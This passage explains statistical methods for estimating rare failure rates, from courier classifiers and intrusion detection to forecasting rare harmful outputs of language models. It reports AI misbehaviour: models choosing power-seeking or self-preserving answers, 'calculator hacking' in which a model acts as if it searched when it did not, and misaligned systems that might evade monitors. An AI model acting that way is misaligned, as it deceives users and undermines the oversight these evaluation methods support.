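The organisation could stage positives by asking 50 volunteers to behave like couriers for a month. If the classifier flagged 48 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity to volunteers would run from 86% to 99.5%, which is narrower than any interval the real positives could provide. But the investigators instructing the volunteers would know only about the 20 couriers they have caught.

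### The DARPA intrusion-detection data

For DARPA, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested several systems for detecting break-ins to computer networks in 1998 and 1999. The goals were to measure what current systems could do and help developers improve them (Lippmann, Cunningham et al., 1999). The laboratory simulated both the attacks and the normal traffic of an Air Force base, partly to protect privacy. Another reason, according to KDnuggets (2007), was that a recording of real traffic would not have reliable labels, because nobody can know the intention behind every connection.

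McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, called it the only large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation, but criticised it at length. The simulation contained about 300 attacks, most of them adapted from existing scripts. McHugh first objected to the mix of attacks, which did not match real networks, where probes, in which an attacker looks for weaknesses, were by far the most common. The simulation had 64 probes, compared with 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine, 99 attempts to disable a service and 34 attempts to get in from outside.

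The mix matters because overall sensitivity is a weighted average. If wₖ is the share of attacks of type k and sₖ is the sensitivity to that type, then

overall sensitivity = Σ wₖsₖ

Suppose a detector catches 90% of probes and 30% of other attacks. Its overall sensitivity is 43% on the DARPA mix, where 21% of attacks are probes, and 84% on a network where 90% are. Reporting sensitivity separately for each attack type avoids this problem. Anyone who knows the real mix can then calculate the overall figure, though for rare targets the mix is often unknown.

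The attacks also hit very few machines. Of 100 attacks in the test data, 45 were aimed at a single computer, and the other 55 at three more machines and a router. A developer could have raised a detector's score by making it ignore the rest of the network. McHugh noted that this would have been easy and that the rules seemed to allow it, but did not accuse anyone of doing it.

Unlike the airport test, the DARPA evaluation used artificial negatives too. Real networks carry a lot of odd but harmless traffic, such as garbled packets and floods from badly written software, and McHugh found no sign that the simulation included it. The simulated traffic was also light, averaging between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on four days that McHugh checked, while a university engineering school with about 1,000 computers averaged around 10,000. Since false alarms come from normal traffic, cleaner and lighter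 traffic could make a detector look much better than it is.

McHugh did not show that any of these flaws had changed the results, and answered the question of whether they mattered with "Perhaps and perhaps not". McHugh argued that the burden of proof lay with the evaluators, who had published no pilot study comparing detectors on simulated and real data. After the evaluation, the data became the basis of the KDD Cup '99 dataset, made for a data-mining competition, according to KDnuggets.

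### Checking the transfer condition with ten real positives

The pilot study that McHugh wanted needs real positives. Suppose the organisation's classifier flags 95% of a very large set of synthetic positives, and the organisation has ten real ones to check this against. If the transfer condition holds, the classifier will flag seven or fewer of the ten only about 1% of the time, so a result that low would be good evidence against it. Eight would not be enough, since a result of eight or fewer has a 9% chance even when the condition holds. The next table shows how often the check would catch a violation:

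| Real sensitivity | Chance that the classifier flags seven or fewer of ten |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |

The check would usually expose a classifier that misses half of all real targets. But if the real miss rate were 20%, four times the synthetic one, the organisation would fail to notice about two times in three. Using all 20 positives in cross-validation would raise the chance of detection from 32% to about 59%, ignoring the fact that each fold has a different classifier. The organisation would need roughly 150 real positives to have an 80% chance of telling a real sensitivity of 90% from a synthetic one of 95%, which is about as many as it would need to measure sensitivity directly, without synthetic positives.

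SHEPHERD's results show the same difficulty with a larger sample. In *Knowledge Graph Sparsification for GNN-based Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2025), SHEPHERD ranked the causal gene first for 13.0% of simulated patients and 17.1% of a subset of real patients from the MyGene2 database. The percentages for the real patients are consistent with a sample of 82, which would put the 95% interval for 17.1% at about 10% to 27%. The real rate could therefore be about a quarter lower than the simulated one or twice as high.

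The organisation could also combine the two kinds of evidence by deciding how many real positives the synthetic test should count as. If the classifier flags nine of ten real positives, a Bayesian interval for its sensitivity runs from 59% to 98%. Counting the synthetic result as 19 hits out of 20 additional positives would narrow this to about 79% to 98%. But the choice of 20 rests on a judgement about how closely the synthetic positives resemble real ones, and ten real positives provide little evidence to confirm that judgement.

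Artificial positives are more dependable for finding weaknesses than for measuring sensitivity. If the classifier misses 40 of 50 volunteers who used a new phone for every trip, a real courier could avoid detection the same way, even if none does so yet. Acting on this finding requires assuming only that such a courier could exist, which is a much weaker assumption than the transfer condition. The same applies when a monitor misses staged misbehaviour by an AI system.

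## Finding more real positives in unlabelled records

The organisation has nearly a million unchecked records, and some may belong to targets. Finding more targets would give it more positives for testing, but each check takes investigators time, so the organisation has to decide which records to label.

Labelling random records is hopeless at this base rate. With one target per 50,000 people, investigators would have to label about 500,000 records to find ten. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that measuring a sensitivity of s with a standard error of w takes about

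s(1 − s) / (w²μ)

random labels, where μ is the base rate. For a sensitivity of 90% and a standard error of five percentage points, that is 1.8 million labels, more than the organisation has records. The equivalent formula for accuracy does not contain μ, which is why a small random sample can measure accuracy well and sensitivity hardly at all.

### Sampling by score

A useful classifier ranks most positives near the top, so investigators can find them faster by checking the highest-scoring records. In stratified sampling, they divide the records into groups by score, label a random sample from each group, and scale up the results to the whole group.

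Suppose hidden targets are much more common than the organisation thought. Investigators label 500 of the 5,000 top-scoring records and 500 of the other 995,000. They find 40 positives in the first sample, which implies about 400 in the top group, since they labelled one record in ten. They find one positive in the second sample, which implies about 1,990 among the other records, since they labelled one in 1,990. If the classifier flags the top 5,000, its estimated sensitivity is 400 out of 2,390, or 17%.

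The general formula is

estimated sensitivity = Σ wᵢyᵢzᵢ / Σ wᵢyᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if labelled record i is a positive, zᵢ is 1 if the classifier flags it, and wᵢ is one divided by the chance that investigators would pick it for labelling. Here the weights are 10 and 1,990.

Without that one positive in the second sample, the estimated sensitivity would have been 100%, although by the rule of three there could still have been about 6,000 missed positives and a sensitivity as low as 6%. Even with that positive, and even if the figure of 400 is exactly right, the 95% interval for one positive in 500 runs from 50 to 11,000 missed positives, which puts sensitivity anywhere between 4% and 89%. The single positive could also be a labelling mistake.

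Missed positives are therefore the main difficulty. To show that sensitivity is at least 90%, investigators would need to label about 67,000 records from the lower group without finding a positive. If the whole population contained only about 20 targets, they could find most of them by labelling all the top 5,000 records. But to rule out three or more missed targets with 95% confidence, they would have to check 63% of the remaining records and find no targets.

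### Importance sampling and low-shot validation

Importance sampling gives each record its own chance of selection instead of using a few groups. The weighted formula stays the same. Sawade and colleagues worked out in 2010 which chances give the most precise estimate. For sensitivity, they are proportional to

(1 − s)√pᵢ for flagged records, and s√pᵢ for unflagged records

where pᵢ is the probability that record i is a positive. If sensitivity is 90%, an unflagged record should have nine times the chance of a flagged one that is equally likely to be a positive. With 400 positives in the top 5,000 records and 40 in the rest, and no way to tell records within a group apart, 98% of the labels should go to the lower group. Even then, 1,000 labels would turn up one of the 40 missed positives only about once in 25 attempts.

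The formula also requires knowing s, which is what the organisation wants to measure, and each pᵢ. Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, estimate these as they go along:

1. Convert the classifier's scores into probabilities, using the labels collected so far. They use isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can rise with the score but never fall.
2. Use these probabilities and the latest performance estimate to calculate each record's chance of selection.
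3. Draw a batch of records and label them. The first batch has ten records, and each later batch is twice as large as the one before.
4. Update the performance estimate and start again.

They tested this by estimating the F1 scores of image classifiers. One collection had over a million images in 1,000 categories, each making up about 0.1% of the total. With 100 labels, the variance of the estimated F1 score was about 0.005, a standard deviation of 0.07. A random sample of 50,000 images gave a standard deviation of 0.055, only slightly better. Their method needed as little as a tenth of the labels that competing methods needed to estimate the score as precisely. It also did well on 95,986 wildlife photographs in which a typical species appeared about 20 times.

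Poms and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the variance from a single run, so that users can tell when they have enough labels. Leaving out a correction for small samples, the formula is

Σ wᵢ²(cᵢ − G)² / (Σ wᵢ)²

where G is the estimated performance and cᵢ is 1 if the classifier got record i right and 0 otherwise. In their experiments, it matched the true variance closely except with very few labels, when it was slightly too low. But for sensitivity, only the positives count in these sums. If investigators find no missed positives, every cᵢ is 1 and G is 1, so the estimated variance is zero. The formula would report perfect certainty in the example where thousands of missed positives were still possible.

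For rare categories, their method also samples only from the top of the ranking. The range starts at a few times the number of flagged records and widens with each batch. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this may undersample missed positives, but found that it reduced the overall error in the F1 score. The approach suits someone comparing image classifiers, but would be a poor choice for an organisation worried about couriers who look ordinary, because a courier ranked 500,000th could not be selected.

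Other studies confirm that sampling by score saves labels, but the savings depend on the score. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) estimated the overall error rate of an Amazon classifier that was wrong on 0.44% of 342,035 cases. With 500 labels, importance sampling was 4.2 times as efficient as random sampling, and combining it with stratification made it 6.3 times as efficient. On a small breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did no better than random sampling.

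Following the score too closely when sampling can also make the estimate less precise. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. Making selection proportional to a risk score, as well as to views, put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample. But in a simulation, using the fourth power of the score made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. Low-scoring violations became so unlikely to enter the sample that each one had a very large weight when it did.

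### Combining human labels with model labels

Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. If a model could label all of the organisation's records, its labels would have the same base-rate problem as the classifier's flags, although there would be no need to choose which records to label. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the model would produce about 50 false positives for each true positive.

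Prediction-powered inference corrects such errors with a small set of human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for a base rate:

estimate = share the model labels positive − (1/m) Σ (model label − human label)

The first term comes from a large set of records with only model labels. The second is the model's average error on m random records that people have also labelled. The estimate is right on average however bad the model is, and it is more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone when the model is accurate. Estimating sensitivity this way requires a similar estimate of the total number of positives, including those the classifier missed.

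The method does badly when positives are very rare. Suppose a million records include 20 targets, and a language model flags 90% of the targets and 0.1% of other people, or 1,018 records in all. Investigators check 1,000 random records, which will almost certainly include no targets. If the model flagged none of those 1,000 people, the estimate is 1,018 targets. If it flagged one, the estimate is 18, and if it flagged two, the estimate is −982. All three outcomes are common. Chen and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error of about 1,000 targets, compared with 141 when using the 1,000 human labels alone, and both are too large for the estimates to be useful in counting 20 people.

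A refined version, PPI++, gives less weight to the model's labels when they correlate poorly with the human ones. In large samples it is never worse than using human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this guarantee can fail in small samples, because PPI++ estimates the correlation from the same few human labels. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 human labels. In the organisation's case, even the ideal weight would reduce the variance by less than 2%. In practice, a human-labelled sample with no positives gives a correlation of zero, so PPI++ would give the model's labels no weight and estimate that there are no targets.

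Using scores to choose which records people label would help. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on AI evaluation with these methods assumes a fixed sampling scheme, but recent extensions allow the choice of records to depend on earlier labels. Human labellers would then quickly remove most of the model's false positives, but the targets it missed would still be scattered among almost a million other people.

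### Inferring performance from the scores

Another approach uses the distribution of scores to estimate how many positives lie on each side of the threshold. Welinder, Welling and Perona (2012), in *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration*, assume that the scores of positives follow one standard curve, such as a normal distribution, and the scores of negatives follow another. The distribution of all scores is then

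p(s) = (1 − μ)p₀(s) + μp₁(s)

where s is now a score, and p₀ and p₁ are the curves for negatives and positives. The method finds the curves and the base rate that best fit all the scores together with a few known labels. Sensitivity is the share of the p₁ curve above the threshold.

On some datasets, mostly from pedestrian detectors, this gave accurate results with 10 or 20 labels. On others, the scores did not fit the assumed curves and the estimates were biased. The datasets had about 800 to 2,000 items, and the positives had to be common enough to affect the shape of the score distribution. Twenty positives among a million scores would not noticeably change it. If the classifier flags about 1,000 negatives, a 2% error in the upper tail of the negative curve would make the estimated number of positives wrong by 20.

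*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to the joint scores of several classifiers, using curves with a more flexible shape. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, the method had about a fifth of the error of using the labels alone, averaged over several tasks and measures. It estimated accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points on average. At the organisation's base rate, however, a sample of that size would contain no positives 98% of the time. Adding classifiers helps when one of them gives a high score to a target the others miss, but a target who gets low scores from all of them looks the same as a negative.

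### Treating the known positives as a random sample

The organisation has 20 known positives, but the other records have no labels. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) shows how to evaluate a classifier in this situation. The method assumes the known positives are a random sample of all positives. If so, the hidden positives should be spread through the classifier's ranking in the same way as the known ones, and the classifier should have the same sensitivity to both.

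The method also needs an estimate of the total number of positives, P. If the classifier flags r of N records and has a sensitivity of s, then

false-positive rate = (r − sP) / (N − P)

The earlier example with 180 undiscovered targets, where precision was 18% instead of 1.8%, relies on the same assumption about hidden positives. Because a sensitivity of 18 out of 20 is uncertain, precision in that example could be between 14% and 19%.

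Sometimes a reliable value of P is available. For example, many people with diabetes are undiagnosed, but medical studies have estimated how common the disease is. The value of P can affect which classifier looks better. Claesen and colleagues give an example with two models. When they counted every unlabelled case as a negative, the first model had an AUC of 72.5% and the second had 73.2%. When they assumed that 10% of the unlabelled cases were positives, the first model scored higher, with 75.5% against 74.7%.

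The estimate of sensitivity depends entirely on the assumption that the known positives are a random sample of all positives, so a wrong value of P does not affect it. Claesen and colleagues tested their method on data where they had chosen the known positives at random, and the estimates were close to the true values. They note that the assumption fails if the selection is biased, as it usually is when investigators find the positives.

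Suppose there are 100 targets, of whom 25 travel conspicuously and 75 live quietly. Investigators have found 19 of the conspicuous targets and one of the quiet ones. The classifier flags 95% of conspicuous targets but only 20% of quiet ones, so its real sensitivity is 39%. It would typically flag 18 or 19 of the 20 known targets, so the organisation would report a sensitivity of 90% or 95%.

If the organisation knew how likely investigators were to find each kind of target, it could weight the known positives accordingly. The one quiet target would then represent 75 people, so the estimated sensitivity would be 99% if the classifier flagged that person and 24% if it did not. If investigators had found no quiet targets, weighting could not help.

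### When investigators check only the flagged cases

The classifier's flags will influence which targets investigators find once the organisation starts using it. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when a patient's test result affects whether doctors do the definitive check, such as a biopsy.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer:

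| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans, so most of the cancers the scan missed are not in the data. Begg and Greenes (1983) correct for this by assuming that the unbiopsied patients in each group have the same cancer rate as the biopsied ones. This gives 50/75 × 100 = 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 5/40 × 400 = 50 among those with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and the false-positive rate falls from 42% to 9%.

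This is the same calculation as in stratified sampling, with weights of 1.33 and 10, and the result depends just as heavily on the number of missed positives. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. In a real study of a test for cervical cancer, 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination, and the corrected sensitivity was 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculated that a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

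They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the disease. Doctors verified the disease status of 10% of the patients, mainly those with high test results. The true AUC was 0.75, but the corrected estimates mostly ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. They were about as imprecise as estimates from a study of 100 fully verified patients, ten of whom have the disease. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true AUC only 77% of the time.

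The correction also assumes that verification depends only on the test result. If doctors chose which patients with normal scans to biopsy because of worrying symptoms, cancer would be more common among those 40 than among the other 360, and the corrected sensitivity would be too low. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to cases where the decision to verify depends on several screening tests, but the extension does not cover reasons that nobody recorded.

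If the organisation's investigators check only flagged people, the correction is impossible, because it would require dividing zero by zero for the unflagged group. Cronin and Vickers suggest planning in advance to verify a random sample of people with negative results, although this means healthy patients undergo unnecessary procedures. The organisation would similarly have to investigate people it had no reason to suspect. If the classifier had missed two targets, checking 10,000 random unflagged people would have only a 2% chance of finding either.

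## Estimating the rate of failures that testing has not shown

The organisation had 20 positives, but developers hope to have no examples of a machine's worst failures before release, such as a fatal crash or a catastrophic act by an AI system. They still need to estimate how often such failures will happen.

### Running without failure

The simplest evidence is a long run in which nothing goes wrong. The rule of three turns it into an upper limit, with miles or hours in place of trials. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to self-driving cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to cover

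ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a major change to the software would cast doubt on the miles already driven.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. A common target was one failure in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic, showing that software meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once. Engineers had hoped that redundancy would reduce the testing needed. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will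 fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But in experiments, separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. Confirming independence at such low rates would also take an impossible amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much a test without failures should change someone's estimate of a system's failure rate. If all failure rates seem equally plausible at the start, after t hours without a failure the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only even odds of a thousand more. Anyone who finishes a feasible test confident that the system fails no more than once per billion hours must have been nearly as confident before it began. That earlier confidence would have to come from other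 evidence, such as how engineers designed the system, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could justify confidence in so low a rate.

Language models are much cheaper to test than cars, but people also use them far more. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million would happen about 2,500 times a day. To show that a given failure happens less than once a day, a developer would need 7.5 billion replies without it, which is three days of all ChatGPT use.

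### Learning where to look from weaker agents

In random testing, nearly all the tests are situations that the system handles easily. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, concentrated on harder situations when testing agents that drove a simulated car or controlled a simulated humanoid body. They trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether an agent would fail, using earlier versions of each agent, saved partway through training, that failed often enough to provide examples. They then used the classifier's predictions to choose tests for the finished agent, and weighted the results to correct for the non-random selection. This method found failures and estimated their rates orders of magnitude faster than random testing.

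The approach works well only if the strong agent fails in the same kinds of situation as the weak ones. Suppose an agent fails in one situation out of 100,000, and testers spend 90% of 10,000 tests on the 1% of situations that look most dangerous. If all the failures lie in that 1%, the testers should see about nine failures, compared with 0.1 in random testing. If half the failures lie elsewhere, the testers should see four or five and will usually estimate the failure rate at about half its true value. If all the failures lie elsewhere, the testers have about a 1% chance of seeing any, compared with nearly 10% in random testing.

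This is a serious worry for AI systems because a weak model may fail by misunderstanding a request, while a stronger one might fail by carrying out a plan the weak model could not have made.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A test that samples only one reply per query can easily miss a failure that the query sometimes produces. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When it instead chose words at random according to their probabilities, and replied 10,000 times to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

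Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, built a forecasting method on this. They call the share of replies to a query that would show the behaviour its elicitation probability. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly pass a single test, but the probability still contains information about danger. The method has five steps:

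1. Draw m queries at random from those the model will face, and measure each one's elicitation probability, p.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate S, the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative.
4. To forecast the worst of n queries, find the score that one query in n should exceed. Setting S to 1/n gives ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.
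5. Convert this score back into a probability, pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel, ln S is roughly linear in the tail.

Suppose the line for a test of 1,000 queries puts the elicitation probability at one in a million for the top 1% of queries and one in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. In powers of ten, the exponent shrank by a third, from −6 to −4, when the queries became ten times rarer, and it should keep shrinking by a third with each further factor of ten. The forecast is then 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst of a million. A behaviour the developer would probably never have seen in testing could become fairly easy to produce with the right query.

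The same line gives two other forecasts. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some level, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad reply when the model answers each of n queries once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments, the elicitation probability was the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, or a key word in it, because computing this takes only one pass through the model. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models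 and their base models. They also tested whether any of 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set up a model for a job) would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which amounts to a log-normal distribution for −ln p. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

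| Forecast | Extreme-value fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, where none exceeded 50% in the test | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Behaviour frequency, system prompts | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The log-normal fit does worse because thousands of ordinary queries determine its shape, and they contain little information about the extremes. It also made the more dangerous error more often, underestimating the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value fit.

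An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The line was fitted to ten points, and another sample of queries would give a different line.

In a more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. Their forecasts for the worst query had an average error of 0.17, and were right in 75% of cases about whether its elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The largest deployments in any of these experiments were about 1,000 times the size of the test. They expect the line to hold for billions of queries, but could not check this.

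### Sampling replies from an altered model

Measuring a probability of one in a million by plain sampling takes millions of replies to a single query. The fixed sentence avoids this cost but ignores every other way to give the same harmful answer. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling, here applied to replies rather than to records. They sample from a proposal model, a copy of the original altered so that harmful replies are more common, and weight each reply back to the original:

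estimated rate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where k is the number of sampled replies, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would write reply xᵢ, q(xᵢ) is the probability that the proposal model would, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge calls the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average for any proposal model that can write every harmful reply the original can.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single sample if one reply can have a very large weight. Suppose a harmful reply can take two forms, A and B, and the original model writes each with a probability of one in a million, so the true rate is two in a million. The proposal model writes A half the time but B only once in 10,000 replies, which gives A a weight of 0.000002 and B a weight of 0.01. About 90% of samples of 1,000 replies contain no B. These samples give an estimate of about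 one in a million, half the true rate, with a usual standard error of only 3% of the estimate. A sample with a single B gives an estimate of about 11 in a million, more than five times the true rate.

Long replies make this problem worse because a reply's weight is the product of one factor per token (a word or part of a word). If the proposal model makes every token of a 50-token reply 10% less likely than the original model does, the reply's weight is about 190.

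Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, express the trade-off in a formula for the variance of the estimate:

variance = (μ²/k) × (1 − r + χ²)/r

Here μ is the true rate, r is the share of the proposal model's replies that are harmful, and χ² measures how much its mix of harmful replies differs from the original model's. In the example, r is about 0.5, which is excellent, but χ² is about 1,250. A sample without any B won't show that χ² is large, because the large value comes entirely from B.

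### Savings, and how researchers checked them

Angell and colleagues made their proposal models by shifting a model's internal activations. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. They checked this against 10,000 plain samples per request, which is too few to confirm much lower rates. Even with ten harmful replies among the 10,000, the 95% interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could check.

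Their method also needs examples of harmful replies to build and tune the proposal model. Yang and colleagues avoid this by retraining a copy of the model on a signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The signal can be rough, but if it ignores some of the ways the event can happen, those ways end up with huge weights.

To check estimates of very low rates, Yang and colleagues chose events whose probability they could calculate by other means, usually the appearance of a particular token in a reply of 10 to 50 tokens. Adding up the model's probabilities for that token at each step gives a precise answer even if the token never appears. They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which are tiny by current standards. For single tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in ten million, the median saving in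 computing was 5,670-fold for estimates that fell within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time. This includes the computing used to train the proposal model. With only 128 replies after training, GPT-2 estimates for these rates were typically within a factor of about 15.

The savings shrank for more complex events. When the event was three given tokens appearing in any order, the largest saving was 11-fold, and the method was less efficient than plain sampling for the more common combinations. An AI system can act harmfully in many more ways than three tokens can be ordered.

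Liu and colleagues use a method called weighted ensembles, which needs no proposal model. It pauses the original model at several points, groups the partial replies by features that may predict harm, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. A partial reply from a rare group gets several continuations, which split its weight. The method drops many partial replies from common groups and transfers their weight to the ones it keeps. The estimate is the total weight of the finished replies that count as harmful.

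They tested this on toxic endings to children's stories, which occurred at a rate of about 1.24 in 100,000. The best versions were about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and a version that grouped openings only by their current toxicity score was less than half as efficient. Over 40 runs, the estimates from one of the good versions averaged within 1% of the reference rate, but the standard deviation of a single run was larger than the rate itself. The reference rate was also imprecise, because it came from about 13 toxic stories in a million, which puts the true rate anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000.

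Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied random inputs instead of random replies. They estimate the chance that a given token is a small model's top choice, at rates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Methods that search for inputs often found none that made the token the top choice, and returned an estimate of zero. Another method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activations, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. They propose splitting the event into stages and multiplying the chances of getting from each stage to the next. For example, nine stages with a one in ten chance each give an overall chance of one in a billion.

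The best method depended on how errors were scored. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the paper's own method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. The method that overestimated did best when underestimates counted much more. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer that method, since false reassurance could do far more harm than an unnecessary delay.

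### When the judge makes mistakes

The formula for importance sampling includes h, the judge's verdict, and the judge is a classifier with the same base-rate problem as the organisation's classifier. If one reply in a million is harmful and the judge's false-positive rate, f, is one in 1,000, the judge will flag about 1,000 harmless replies for each harmful one. Better sampling does not fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how often the judge flags replies.

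With importance sampling, the error can also appear in some samples and not in others. Suppose half of the proposal model's replies are harmful, and the model has none of the imbalance between A and B in the earlier example. A sample of 1,000 replies then contains about 500 harmless ones, each with a weight of about 2. In roughly 60% of samples, the judge labels all of these correctly and the estimate is close to one in a million. If the judge labels just one of them harmful, that adds 2/1,000 and raises the estimate to one in 500.

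Subtracting the expected false alarms would require a very precise estimate of f. To keep false alarms below a tenth of a failure rate of one in a million, f must be below one in ten million. Showing this by the rule of three takes 30 million harmless replies without a false alarm, and their labels would have to be more reliable than the judge's. People could instead review every reply the judge flags, which is practical for 1,000 flagged replies but not for the million it would flag among a billion. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could do harm that evades detection.

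The definition of harm also affects the rate. In another of Liu and colleagues' story experiments, lowering the toxicity threshold for harm from 5 to 3 raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Their method could reuse its samples to estimate the new rate with little error, but reusing samples from the proposal models gave estimates about 60% too low.

Yang and colleagues mostly avoided judge error, and Parulekar and Liu avoided it throughout, by choosing events that software can recognise with certainty. The most convincing estimates of rates near one in a billion are therefore for how often ordinary tokens appear.

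### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has compared forecasts with what happened after release, an approach it has also called production evaluations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the previous model, after removing identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
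2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another model as a grader to count replies that show each kind of misbehaviour. These rates are the forecasts.
4. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare.

For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They improved the procedure after the model's release, but fixed the forecasts before looking at the results. Some of the rates, per 100,000 replies, were:

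| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast (35.2 per 100,000 compared with 1.7). Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

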